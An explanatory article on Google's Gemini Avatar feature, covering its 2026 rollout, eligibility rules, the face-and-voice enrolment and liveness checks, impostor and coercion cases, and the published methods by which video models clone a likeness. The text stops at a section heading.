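# Gemini Avatar: Google's tool for making an AI clone of yourself

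## What Gemini's Avatar feature is and how it was released

Avatar is a feature of Gemini, Google's AI assistant, that lets people make videos of themselves without filming anything new. A user records their face and voice once, which takes a couple of minutes, and Google stores the result as an "avatar", a digital version of that user. The user can then type a description of a scene, mention themselves in it, and get back a short clip in which a figure with their face and voice acts it out. Google announced the feature in May 2026 with Gemini Omni, the family of models that generates the videos, and began rolling it out widely to paying subscribers in early June. It also offers avatars on YouTube, in Flow (its AI filmmaking tool) and in Vids (its video editor for office work), on terms that vary by product.

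### From a typed prompt to a finished clip

Joe Maring tried the feature in early June for Android Authority's *I just used Gemini Avatar to make an AI clone of myself* (2026). Users don't have to supply much. Maring, for example, asked for a video of "me" in a T-shirt with the site's logo, at the Google campus, among the Android figurines.

To put themselves into a prompt like this, users type "@me", or "@" and their own name, and tap the name when it pops up. They can also pick the avatar from the menu for adding files. The app attaches the stored avatar to the request, and the rest of the prompt describes the clothes, setting and companions. Maring was not filmed at the campus for the clip and did not need to own the shirt. The prompt also left out the camera angle, gestures and any speech, so the model made those up. The result looked "shockingly similar" to Maring, who could still see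 that it was AI but was not sure a parent would.

Users without an idea can start from the app's ready-made styles, such as anime or an 80s music video. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* suggests prompts that have the user singing with an orchestra and facing a dragon.

The clip comes from Omni, a generative video model that has learned from many existing videos how things look and move, and that produces new footage to fit a request. Omni accepts any mix of text, images, audio and video as input. Users can then revise the result in conversation, asking for a different background or camera angle while the characters stay the same. An avatar gives the model a particular person to depict. On its help page, YouTube describes its own avatar as an extension of "ingredients-to-video", where a creator supplies reference material for what should appear in a clip. On that description,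 an avatar is a saved ingredient, separate from the clips made with it. Users who delete their avatar can't make new videos with it, but the videos they have already published stay up, according to Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar*.

Google capped clips at 10 seconds at launch. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) describes the cap as a deployment choice rather than a limit of the model. At an ordinary speaking pace, 10 seconds holds about 25 words, which is enough for a greeting or a joke. Anything longer requires joining clips together.

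### Likeness, digital replica and deepfake

Three terms come up constantly in arguments about such videos, and people often use them loosely.

A person's likeness is the set of features by which others recognise them. For an avatar, these are the face and voice. Maring's T-shirt is not part of Maring's likeness, even if Maring wears it often.

A digital replica is any computer-generated copy of a real person's likeness, whether or not the person agreed to it. A deepfake is realistic synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. Most avatar videos are both. The campus clip, for example, copies Maring's face and realistically shows an outing that never happened. An anime version might still be a replica if friends would recognise the character, but it would not be a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for real footage.

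Google Vids presents a harder case. In *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates* (Luk, 2026), a Google product manager suggests typing out a quick update and letting the avatar deliver it. If someone does this and means every word, the video is still a deepfake by the definition above, though an authorised one, because it shows them saying something they wrote but never said aloud.

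The definition of "deepfake" used here doesn't depend on whether the person shown agreed, because someone can agree to a clip that still misleads its audience. Some readers will find the label harsh, since it usually sounds like an accusation. But if the word implied wrongdoing, it would be hard to ask separately whether the person agreed and whether the audience was misled.

### From "Characters" to a public release

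Signs of the feature appeared months before Google announced it, some of them in teardowns, in which journalists search an app's code for unfinished functions. On 4 February 2026, Android Authority's *Gemini could soon offer Apple-like 3D avatars* (2026) described a "Characters" menu entry in a test version of the Google app for Android. The entry opened a screen for recording a selfie video, but recording did not yet work. The site had recently learned of a "Likeness" feature for Gemini on the web and had assumed it was a way to check whether a video was AI-generated. It now withdrew that assumption and guessed that the finished character might stand in for its owner on video calls.

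By 24 March the guess looked doubtful. Google had changed the name to "Avatar" in a newer build, and Android Authority's *Gemini could soon digitally clone you into a 3D avatar* (2026) quoted interface text inviting users to add themselves to "any frame you create" by typing @me. That wording fits generated pictures and videos much better than calls.

YouTube, which Google owns, released its version first. Avatars were rolling out for Shorts, YouTube's format for brief vertical videos, by 9 April, when PetaPixel's *YouTube Shorts Now Lets Creators Clone Themselves in Videos* (2026) reported on them. 9to5Google's *YouTube Shorts will use AI to make avatars* covered the same launch and gave a limit of eight seconds per clip. PPC Land's *YouTube brings Gemini Omni and personal avatars to Shorts at Google I/O* (2026) dates the release to 19 May, the day of Google's annual developer conference,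 but the April report shows that this is too late. Omni was the new product that day, and YouTube (2026) announced it for its remixing tool and the YouTube Create app. Because avatars rolled out gradually, many creators may well have first seen both at the same time.

The official date for the Gemini app is also 19 May. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presented Omni Flash, the first model in the family, and named avatars as one of its uses. The entry for that day in Google's *Release Notes* (2026) includes "a custom AI avatar that looks and sounds like you". The wide rollout took about two weeks longer. Google's Gemini account posted instructions on 1 June, and on 3 June Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (2026) reported that the feature was reaching paying subscribers generally.

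Vids followed on 16 July. In September, 石井 (2026) found in *Gemini「アバター」日本仮解禁* that a working avatar setting had appeared in the Japanese version of the iPhone app. The menu entry was in Japanese, but the recording instructions were still in English, and the Android app did not show the setting. People in Japan could already use avatars by switching the app to English, so this was more a translation than a launch in a new country. 石井 called it a provisional release, which seems right.

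At the end of October Google let users share their avatars with friends, as Priyadarshini (2026), in *Google makes Gemini's AI avatars social*, reported.

### Who can use it

In June, Google required users of avatars in the Gemini app to be at least 18 and have a personal Google Account with a paid Google AI plan. Avatars worked only in English and were unavailable in Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

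The regional exclusion is easy to miss because Google described Omni's release as global and wrote in its release notes only that feature availability "varies by region". Under those terms, a subscriber in Paris could generate Omni videos from May but could not record an avatar to appear in them.

AI Plus, the cheapest of the plans, was enough to use avatars in the Gemini app, though accounts have differed on this. Google announced Omni Flash in the app for Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers, and the avatar help page required "a Google AI plan" without naming a tier. Maring lists the same three plans as eligible. The confusion probably comes from Vids, where the rules were stricter. Google's *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026) lists Pro and Ultra as the only consumer plans, and anyone who took that announcement to cover avatars in general would wrongly conclude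 that Plus subscribers had no access.

Google has since loosened the plan requirement. In June, the help page listed a plan as a requirement for creating an avatar and, in a separate tip, for making a video with it. By 31 October, Google had removed the plan from the requirements for creating an avatar, but making a video with one still appears to require it. An avatar can be useful without video because Gemini can also place avatars in still images, and the sharing function gives people another reason to record one.

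The other products have their own rules:

- **Flow** uses the same avatar as the Gemini app, so one recording serves for both.
- **YouTube** keeps a separate avatar. Its owner must be 18 or older and own a YouTube channel, and YouTube's help page mentions no paid plan. A person who has already recorded an avatar for Gemini has to record again for YouTube, and deleting one set of recordings leaves the other in place.
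- **Vids** opened to most business and enterprise editions of Workspace, Google's office suite, as well as to nonprofits and some education customers. Google switched the feature on by default and let administrators turn it off. The limits on age, language and region were the same as in the Gemini app.

Vids changed again in November. McNeal (2026) reports in *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* that Google announced free avatars in Vids for personal accounts at the start of the month, then postponed the plan a day later without giving a reason. The free version was released on 17 November. Google (2026) describes it as a way to narrate videos with a likeness made from a selfie and a voice recording.

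As of early December, people can have their avatar speak in a Vids video for free, but they apparently still need a subscription to make a video with an avatar in the Gemini app, where the feature became known. The age limit of 18 and the exclusion of the EEA, Switzerland and the UK still seem to apply. The free release in Vids is the latest change on record.

### Other products that share the name

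Google uses the word "avatar" for several things, and some of them copy nobody.

Google Vids alone has three kinds of avatar. It has long offered stock presenters, which are invented people who read out a script, and in June Google opened these to free accounts. 9to5Google's *AI avatars in Google Vids are now available for free users* reports a limit of 10 generations a month, which users can divide between presenters and other generated video. *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier* (Mehta, 2026) describes a "custom avatar", available since 3 November, that a user can make by uploading a single photo. It copies a face but not a voice, so the user has to choose from a set of existing voices. The steps that Mehta lists require an image file but not a live person in front of a camera, so we can't assume that the custom avatar has the safeguards of the third kind, the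 "personal avatar", which requires a recording session.

Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar, released on 24 September, is less closely related to the personal avatar feature. *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (Chang and Zheng, 2026) presents it as a near real-time visual presence for Gemini's conversational AI. It gives a face to the automated agents that companies use for tasks like customer service. *Google's new Gemini Live Avatars* (McNeal, 2026) reports that it matches its lip movements to speech in 97 languages and can carry out a task, such as checking a guest into a hotel, during the conversation. Only Gemini Enterprise customers can get it. The face represents a piece of software and Gemini generates its words, whereas in a personal avatar video a named individual appears to be talking.

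Headset likenesses are more similar to Gemini's avatars, which explains the wrong guess in February. A headset covers half the wearer's face on a video call, so Google's Android XR system and Apple's Vision Pro show the other callers a realistic digital version of the wearer instead. This is also a digital replica, but the wearer is present and speaking live, whereas a Gemini avatar can speak or sing without its owner being there.

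Companies such as HeyGen sold recorded clones to businesses before Google did. An employee records some footage, types a script, and receives a video of their double reading it aloud, typically for training or marketing. Personal avatars in Google Vids do much the same job. The Gemini app differs mainly in that it sells the clone to ordinary subscribers and can put it in invented scenes as easily as behind a desk.

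### The speech editing that Google held back

Google included avatars in the May launch. It withheld a different function, the editing of speech and other audio in existing videos, and wrote that it was still testing how to offer this "responsibly". The Next Web reported in its headline that Google had held back "avatar mode", but this doesn't match the article beneath it or Google's own account.

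Suppose a user has a real video of a colleague giving a talk. The user could ask Omni for a new background or different lighting. Speech editing would also let the user change the words, so the colleague would appear to say the new ones in their own voice, without having recorded anything for Google or even knowing about the edit. An avatar can also make a person appear to say things they never said, but that person must first record their own face and voice.

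In the announcement, Google presented avatars as the way for users to start making videos with their own voice, though it also listed voice references among the inputs that Omni accepts. The protection provided by the recording session depends on whether the person recording is the account's owner.

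## Recording a face and voice, and checking who is in front of the camera

Google builds an avatar from a recording session called enrolment. The session is also Google's main chance to check whose face and voice it is copying.

### The recording session

In the Gemini phone app, the user opens the settings and taps "Avatar", "Get started" and, on the agreement screen, "I agree". They then give the app access to the camera and microphone and start recording. When Maring did this for Android Authority, the app showed a series of numbers to read aloud and, after a few of these, instructions to look straight into the camera and then turn right and left. A photo of Maring then appeared on a page titled "Your avatar".

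On a computer, the user starts from the menu for adding files and gets a QR code. According to Google, the user then scans the code with a phone or tablet, records on that device, and returns to the computer to finish. Anyone unhappy with the result can press "Retake" immediately or later. YouTube uses much the same procedure for its separate avatar and calls it a "live selfie".

Google hasn't broken down what it does with each part of the recording, but most of the steps could serve two purposes:

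| Step | What the video model can get from it | What it could add as security |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement screen | Nothing | A record that someone using the account accepted the terms |
| Camera and microphone access | Picture and sound | New footage from the device instead of an uploaded file |
| Reading numbers aloud | The voice, and the mouth in motion | Evidence that the speech is new |
| Looking ahead and turning the head | The face from the front and both sides | Evidence of a solid head instead of a flat picture |
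| Preview and retake | A better recording if the first is poor | Little, since an impostor could be the one looking at the preview |
| QR code | Footage from a phone's camera | A link between the phone and the account open on the computer |

Google's recording tips are similar. Users should hold the phone at eye level in a quiet, evenly lit place. They can wear ordinary glasses, but not sunglasses, a mask or a hat. There should be no other voices, and no people or pictures of faces in the background, presumably because a second face would make it unclear which one to copy or check. Google says the tips help users get their recording "accepted", so it must reject some recordings. It doesn't explain whether it rejects them for poor quality, suspected fraud, or both.

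### Why users read out numbers

The numbers are partly a safeguard. Nicole Brichtova, a director of product management at Google DeepMind, pointed to them when addressing concerns about deepfakes, according to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts* (2026).

They would work as a "challenge and response", in which the app asks the user to supply, on the spot, something they could not have known in advance. An impostor's old video of a colleague reading out a phone number would be useless unless the app happened to ask for the same digits. With six random digits, the chance of a match is one in a million. If the app always asked for the same digits, a recording that worked once would work every time.

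Google hasn't disclosed how it picks the numbers, or whether its software checks that the user read the right ones. The head turn is a weaker challenge than reading the numbers because there are only a few ways to turn.

A perfectly unpredictable challenge rules out old recordings, but not software that can generate a new response. In the *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025), the technology policy director of Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, told a Senate subcommittee that people could already swap faces and voices in real time. A good liveness check therefore also has to look for signs that the person on camera is synthetic.

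Active checks require the user to do something, such as blink or turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the images. Google's session has active elements, and Google may also run a passive check on the same footage, but it hasn't said so.

### Presence, ownership, age and agreement

The claim that Google "verifies" the people who make avatars could mean that it checks whether a live person is present, whether that person owns the account, whether they are an adult, or whether they agree to be cloned. A recording can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

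Google says it "may" use the recordings, with help from human reviewers, to verify that the user is "a real person giving Google permission" to make the avatar. This is the closest it comes to claiming that it checks whether the person is present. Google doesn't say whether every recording gets this check or how the check works. For anyone worried about strangers cloning them from photos, this check matters most. Google copies whichever face is in front of the camera, so if the check works, enrolment can't produce a clone of someone who isn't there.

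Google says the account owner must do the recording, and McNeal reports that Vids restricts personal avatars to the account holder's likeness. To enforce this, Google would have to compare the recorded face with one it already knows is the owner's.

Google does compare faces elsewhere. Its *Take, manage & use a selfie video* explains that people locked out of their account can record a short video of their face, which Google matches against one they saved earlier. People who complain about AI-generated content that shows them must also pass a selfie check, which helps Google confirm who they are. But Google states that it doesn't use avatar recordings to identify anyone. If that is accurate, there is no face match for avatars, and the only safeguards are the instruction and the account login. Someone who borrows a friend's unlocked phone could then probably record an avatar in the friend's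 account.

One argument against including the match is that it would turn a recording made for entertainment into a means of identification. Many users might dislike that even more than the risk of a friend misusing their phone.

Google requires users to be 18 or over and tells them not to let minors record themselves. But a parent's account meets the age requirement even if their 15-year-old does the recording. Google is researching how to estimate age from faces, and people who submit a selfie video to sign in or unlock a feature can choose to let Google use the video for this research. Google hasn't said whether it estimates the age of people who record avatars.

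The user has to tap "I agree", allow access to the camera and microphone, and follow the prompts, which would be hard to do by accident. However, Google doesn't say whether it checks that the person who tapped the button is also the person in the recording. The numbers that users say aloud are little evidence of agreement because they have no meaning. If users had to say "I agree to Google making a copy of my face and voice" instead, the recording would at least show that the speaker had been told what it was for, though that might not make the agreement valid.

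### Consent checks in voice-cloning products

Some companies have asked for much less than Google does. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* described an assessment of six voice-cloning products. The researchers tried to clone a Consumer Reports employee's voice with each one, using publicly available audio of the employee.

The researchers succeeded with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only had them tick a box to confirm that they had the legal right to clone the voice, or make a similar declaration. Descript and Resemble AI required the customer to speak a specific phrase first. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) notes that even these stricter checks could fail.

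The researchers also found that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name, an email address or both from customers. Descript therefore knew little about its customers, although it did check the speaker. ElevenLabs asked customers for more information but had no technical check on whose voice it was cloning. Brookman recommended that companies both have the speaker record a unique script and collect customers' credit card details so that someone can trace a fraudulent clone to a customer.

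Gemini's enrolment compares well with that of the four weaker products. It records a person live, and the numbers partly serve the purpose of a unique script, although they don't include a statement of consent.

Google may now be less able to trace customers who make avatars. A paid plan usually gives it a customer's payment details, but personal avatars in Vids are now free, so it may have no payment details for people who record one there. Google has other ways to check that a real person is behind an account. Its *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* lists text messages, selfie videos, government ID and vouching by another account holder, but it doesn't mention avatars.

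The assessment is well over a year old, and the six companies may have changed their practices since. The newer independent tests described below measure liveness checks and don't cover consent.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A liveness check can fail by letting an impostor through (a false acceptance) or by turning an honest user away (a false rejection).

ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard, sets out how to measure both errors for "presentation attacks", in which someone shows the camera a fake such as a printed photo or a mask. Testers present the system with attacks and honest users, and count the mistakes in each group. The standard calls the false acceptance rate the Attack Presentation Classification Error Rate (APCER) and the false rejection rate the Bona Fide Presentation Classification Error Rate (BPCER).

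In the version given by *Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (2025), the software gives each recording a score *s* and accepts it if the score is at least some threshold *τ*. Then:

- **APCER** = attacks with *s* ≥ *τ*, divided by all attacks
- **BPCER** = honest recordings with *s* < *τ*, divided by all honest recordings

A higher threshold stops more impostors but also refuses more honest users. Either rate is nearly meaningless alone, since a system that refused everybody would have a false acceptance rate of zero. One solution is to fix the false acceptance rate and report the false rejection rate. For example, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, describes BPCER20, the false rejection rate when the false acceptance rate is 5%. The survey also notes that researchers evaluate digital manipulation separately, so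 a good result against photos and masks may not carry over to altered video.

To see what such rates would mean for avatars, suppose that 1,000,000 honest people and 1,000 impostors try to enrol (both figures are invented). If the check has a false rejection rate of 2% and a false acceptance rate of 1%, it would refuse 20,000 honest people and 990 impostors, and admit 10 impostors. About 95% of the people refused would be honest, so the company would mostly hear legitimate complaints and would be tempted to lower the threshold.

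Allowing retries helps more honest users pass, but it also lets in more impostors. If everyone can try twice and each attempt is independent, only 400 honest users fail both times. But if the 1,000 impostors can each try ten times, about 96 of them get in. Real attempts aren't independent, because someone sitting in a dark room is likely to fail again, but a limit on attempts clearly matters. In its general check that an account owner is a real person, Google makes people wait 30 days after two unsuccessful selfie videos, but it gives no limit for avatar recordings.

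Google doesn't appear to have published either error rate for avatar enrolment or named a standard that its check meets, so outsiders can only look at how similar systems perform.

### What independent tests have found

The lighting tip is important. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems on selfies that 634 paid volunteers took with three models of phone. The vendors had set their systems to reject about 1% of honest users. To meet the researchers' more lenient benchmark, a system had to reject under 3% on each of the three phones.

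Seven of the nine systems met the benchmark in office lighting with staff helping the volunteers. Four met it when the volunteers used an automatic selfie app on their own, and only one met it in very dim light. One system rejected almost nobody in office lighting but rejected 66% of the people who used an iPhone 14 in the dim room.

From these results, the researchers estimated that a typical system that wrongly rejects 1.4% of honest users in office lighting would reject 2.8% with the automatic app and 5.4% in dim light. Per million honest users, that is 14,000, 28,000 and 54,000 rejections.

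The automatic app is the closest match to recording an avatar at home. However, the lighting in that part of the test was also warmer, so the lack of staff may not explain the whole increase. The study tested only honest users, so a system could have done well by accepting nearly everyone.

The US Department of Homeland Security has since measured both kinds of error in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, with liveness results released in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports on six active and 12 passive systems. Eight of the passive systems met the department's limit for false rejections, but only one met its limit for false acceptances. Two of the active systems met the limit for false rejections, and three met the limit for false acceptances.

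The article gives figures for three systems. Applied to the invented million honest users and 1,000 impostors, they look like this:

| System | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate | Honest users refused | Impostors admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | under 0.5% | 1.7% | under 5,000 | 17 |
| Idemia (active) | 4.8% | 3.3% | 48,000 | 33 |
| Unnamed active system | about 6% | 0% | about 60,000 | 0 |

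None of the three achieves both the 2% and the 1% of the example above, so that example may be optimistic. The 0% covers only the attacks that the testers tried. Google's check could be better or worse than any of these.

Even if Google announced that its check had passed a laboratory test, that might not show how often the check rejects honest users. Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta* explains that iBeta, a well-known testing laboratory, requires a false acceptance rate of 0% but often allows false rejections of up to 15%, and publishes only that a product has passed. At a 15% rate, the check would refuse 150,000 of the million honest users. Paravision sells liveness checks and did well in the government's test, so it has an interest in making this point.

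### Twins, false names and coercion

A liveness check that never made a mistake would still leave some difficult cases.

Even if an avatar is restricted to its owner's likeness, someone else may share that likeness. Suppose Anna and Beth are identical twins, and Anna records an avatar in her own account. She is an adult, is present and agrees. Beth's colleagues could still easily mistake the person in the videos for Beth, who never agreed to anything. Google couldn't prevent this at enrolment without stopping Anna from using her own face.

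If Anna recorded in Beth's account instead, a face match might not catch her. Look-alikes are enough of a problem that the Department of Homeland Security set a separate goal for them when it tested systems that match selfies to identity documents. Paravision's *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud* states that only Paravision met it. This is the company's own press release, and resisting look-alikes in general is probably easier than telling identical twins apart.

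Someone could also use a false name. Suppose Carl opens a new Google account in his colleague Dana's name and records his own face. He is a live adult who agrees to the recording, and he arguably owns the account, since he opened it. The avatar copies Carl's likeness rather than Dana's, but with her name attached it might fool people who have never seen her.

Comparing Carl's face with an earlier selfie video wouldn't help, because a new account has none and Carl would record the first one himself. Google would need evidence from outside the account, such as a government ID to match to his face. If Carl wanted Dana's face as well as her name, the presence check would be the only one of the four that he couldn't get past by lying alone.

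Coercion is the hardest case. If Eve's partner forces her to record an avatar in her own account, she is present, owns the account, is an adult and taps "I agree", so an accurate liveness check should accept her. Google doesn't say whether its human reviewers look for signs of distress, and Eve may have good reason to hide them. Requiring a spoken statement of consent wouldn't solve this, since her partner could force her to read it.

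Eve can delete the recordings afterwards if she still controls the account. Google could also ask her to confirm her decision a few days later, which would help if she were alone by then.

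## How a short recording becomes a speaking video, and how close the likeness is

After enrolment, Google has at most a couple of minutes of footage, in which the person shows their face from the front and both sides and reads numbers aloud. Omni can then show that person singing with an orchestra, although the recording includes no singing.

Google has explained little about how Gemini Avatar turns a short recording into a speaking video. Other researchers have published methods that could do this, and several studies have measured how often people mistake clones for real people.

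### What Google has disclosed about Omni

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (May 2026) has one sentence on the design of Omni Flash, the first Omni model. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are lists of numbers, and a mechanism called attention lets tokens draw information from one another. The same request can therefore include a photo of a face and a typed sentence.

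Google trained the model on audio, video, images and text, with written captions for the audio and video. It filtered the training videos for quality, safety and compliance, and removed videos that were too similar to others. Google doesn't name the datasets or give their size in the model card.

According to the card, Omni Flash still has difficulty with complex motion, accurate text, and full consistency through a series of edits. Repeated edits could therefore alter an avatar's face, and the logo on its T-shirt could come out wrong.

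The May card doesn't mention avatars. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an update to that card on 27 August and a card for a newer model, Omni 1.2 Flash, on 5 November. But Google doesn't appear to have published a technical account of how it turns an enrolment recording into an avatar.

What Google lets other users of Omni do offers some clues. On its product page, Google DeepMind invites people to supply reference images, or up to three seconds of video, to keep a character consistent. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* describes the version that developers could use from 30 June, which takes up to 10 images per prompt but no audio files. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* also lists audio as unsupported. So developers could give those versions photos of a person but not a separate recording of the person's voice, whereas an avatar includes both.

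The newer model, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, may produce better avatars. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, reports that it makes clips of up to 15 seconds, long enough for about 37 words, and that only Ultra subscribers can use it in the Gemini app for now. Google promises that characters will change less from shot to shot, and that speech will sound more natural and match the lips better. Nangia (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, Google's announcement, also lists "stronger consistency". These improvements are Google's own claims, and none of the tests discussed below used this model.

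### Methods that could produce an avatar

One published approach is to fine-tune a model on one person. Engineers keep training the model on pictures of that person until its weights, the numbers it has learned, encode the face. *ID-LoRA* (Dahan, Yanuka and colleagues, 2026) cites DreamBooth, a 2023 method for still images, as an example.

Fine-tuning every weight for every customer would be expensive. A cheaper variant called LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For example, a layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA can build the correction by multiplying two thin grids, 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, which together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. The company still has to run the training and store the result for each person.

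Reference conditioning avoids this. The company trains the model once to copy whoever appears in the samples sent with a request, which might be a few photos and a short voice recording. The company can then add a new customer by storing their samples, without changing the model's weights.

A third approach uses an explicit 3D model of the head. FLAME, a widely used example from 2017, represents the head as a mesh controlled by separate sets of numbers for head shape, expression, and the position of the neck, jaw and eyes. Software estimates the head shape from a recording and keeps it fixed, then varies the other numbers to make the head talk. The proportions stay correct when the head turns. But FLAME doesn't include hair, clothes or a background, so other software has to draw them.

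Reference conditioning seems the most likely method for Gemini. Maring could use the avatar immediately after recording it, and the other tester at Android Authority saw a digital version within seconds, which leaves little time for training. Reference conditioning would also fit YouTube's description of its avatar as an extension of "ingredients-to-video". This evidence isn't conclusive, because Google could train a small correction in the background or combine methods. *Identity as Presence* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for instance, estimates FLAME's numbers when preparing reference pictures but leaves the drawing to a generative model.

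Android Authority's early name for the feature, "3D avatar", isn't good evidence that it uses a 3D head, since the site had seen only menus and interface text.

### Reference conditioning step by step

Chen and colleagues, at Tencent and Peking University, and Dahan and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University, have each built a system that copies a face and a voice together. Both adapt versions of LTX-2, a model that generates video and sound at the same time. Omni may differ from them in many details.

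An encoder has to compress the reference pictures into tokens because raw video contains so much data. The clips that Dahan and colleagues generate last just under five seconds and contain about 127 million pixels across all frames. LTX-2's encoder shrinks the height and width by a factor of 32 each and the number of frames by a factor of eight, which leaves roughly 16,000 positions to fill.

Chen and colleagues' system accepts either one picture of a person or several from different angles. The head turn in Google's enrolment would provide several angles. With only a front view, the model would have to estimate the shape of the nose in profile.

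**Encoding the voice.** A second encoder does the same for sound, using a spectrogram, which charts a sound's energy at each pitch over time. Chen and colleagues use five seconds of reference speech.

If two people appear in a clip, the system also has to match each voice to the right face. Chen and colleagues assign each person a list of numbers and add it to both that person's face tokens and voice tokens, which marks them as belonging together.

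**Generating the clip from noise.** In training, the researchers take a real clip and mix it with random noise:

mixture = (1 − *t*) × clean + *t* × noise

The clip goes from clean at *t* = 0 to pure noise at *t* = 1. The model learns to estimate the direction from clean to noise so that it can move from noise back to a clean clip. Suppose one number in the clean clip is 2 and the random number is 10. Halfway between them, the mixture is 6. The direction is 10 − 2 = 8, and subtracting half of that from 6 gives 2.

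To make a new clip, the model starts with pure noise, uses the prompt and the references to estimate how to change it, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. Dahan and colleagues use 30 steps. At each step, the unfinished video and sound can draw on the reference tokens through attention. Chen and colleagues block attention in the opposite direction so the noise can't corrupt the references.

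The person's voice can still fade during this process. To strengthen it, Dahan and colleagues make each estimate twice, with and without the voice sample, and exaggerate the difference:

final = without + 4 × (with − without)

If the estimate is 1.0 without the sample and 1.2 with it, the final value is 1.8, which gives more weight to whatever is particular to this speaker.

The model could also just copy the reference photo, including its pose and expression. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues train it on references from a different clip of the same person than the one it has to reproduce. Copying the photo no longer works, so the model has to learn what stays the same about a person between clips. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, describes this separation of identity from motion as one of the main reasons deepfakes have improved.

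**Keeping lips and speech in sync.** An older approach generates the speech first and then fits a moving face to it. The two newer systems generate sound and picture in parallel, using each to guide the other at every step, so a "p" sound and the closing of the lips can develop together. Chen and colleagues also use software to discard training clips in which the lips and speech don't match.

Dahan and colleagues compared their system with three that generate the voice separately, and with Kling 2.6 Pro, a commercial model. In the test with new footage of celebrities, their system had a lip-sync error of 8.49 (lower is better), compared with 9.49 for Kling and between 10.60 and 11.86 for the other three.

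Generating everything together also lets the written prompt affect the sound. A separate voice-cloning system tends to reproduce the calm delivery and quiet room of the original recording, even when the user asks for an angry shout on a windy hill.

### What reading numbers reveals about a voice

Timbre is the quality that makes two people sound different when they say the same word at the same pitch and loudness. It depends largely on the shape of the throat, mouth and nose, so nearly every vowel carries information about it. The English words zero to nine contain a wide range of vowels, which is why a few of them can be enough to capture how someone sounds.

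A list of numbers read aloud is a poor sample of how someone talks, because people tend to read it at an even pace, with the same rise and fall each time. The recording won't show whether they speed up when excited, pause before a punchline, or trail off at the end of sentences. A model has to fill in these habits from the speech of other people in its training data.

It also has to fill in some mouth movements. None of the ten digits contains a "p", "b" or "m", the sounds that close the lips, so if users read only digits, the camera never records their lips meeting in speech. Users may read more than digits, though. *Going hands-on with Google’s new Gemini Omni AI avatar feature* (Payne, 2026) describes reading "random phrases and numbers", while Android Authority's testers mention only numbers.

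Lyu, a computer scientist who studies deepfakes, argues that a few seconds of audio are now enough to make a convincing voice clone with natural rhythm, emphasis and pauses. This may well be right, but a clone can have a natural rhythm that differs from the person's own. A man who mumbles could get a clone that speaks like a newsreader, and strangers wouldn't notice anything wrong.

Short recordings contain some information about rhythm. Dahan and colleagues say their exaggeration step strengthens features including timbre, speaking rhythm and pronunciation. Their system also lets users set the speaking style in the prompt. If Omni works similarly, users who find their avatar flat could ask for an excited delivery, but they would get the model's version of excitement instead of their own.

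Google could collect better evidence by asking users an unexpected question and recording 30 seconds of their answer. This would still be hard to fake with an old recording, and it would show how the person talks when they aren't reading. But it would make enrolment longer and more awkward.

### Measuring likeness

Likeness depends on what other people recognise, so the most direct way to measure it is to ask them. Researchers also use automatic scores, which are cheaper.

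For faces, they use a face-recognition network that turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. They then calculate the cosine similarity of the two lists, which measures how closely they point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (*A* · *B*) / (|*A*| × |*B*|)

The top is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the bottom is the product of the two lengths. The score is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

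Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough for an example:

- **Enrolment photo:** (3, 4, 0)
- **Frame from an avatar video:** (4, 3, 0)
- **Photo of the user's brother:** (0, 4, 3)

Each list has a length of 5. The photo and the avatar frame score (12 + 12 + 0) / 25 = 0.96. The photo and the brother score (0 + 16 + 0) / 25 = 0.64. At a threshold of 0.7, only the avatar passes as the same person, but at 0.6 the brother does too. As with the liveness checks, whoever sets the threshold has to decide which errors to accept.

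Speaker similarity works the same way with embeddings of voices, and a score means little unless you know which network produced it. In Dahan and colleagues' test with new footage of celebrities, their clones averaged 0.477 against the real speakers, 24% better than Kling's 0.385. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a different network to find pairs of different people with similar voices, and those pairs averaged 0.6. The two scales aren't comparable, so the higher score doesn't mean that two different people sound more alike than a person and their clone.

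Dahan and colleagues also asked annotators to compare clips of their clones with clips of Kling's. 73% preferred their clones for similarity of voice, and 65% for speaking style. Both sets of clones could still be poor likenesses, because the annotators only judged which was better.

### Why a good score can still feel wrong

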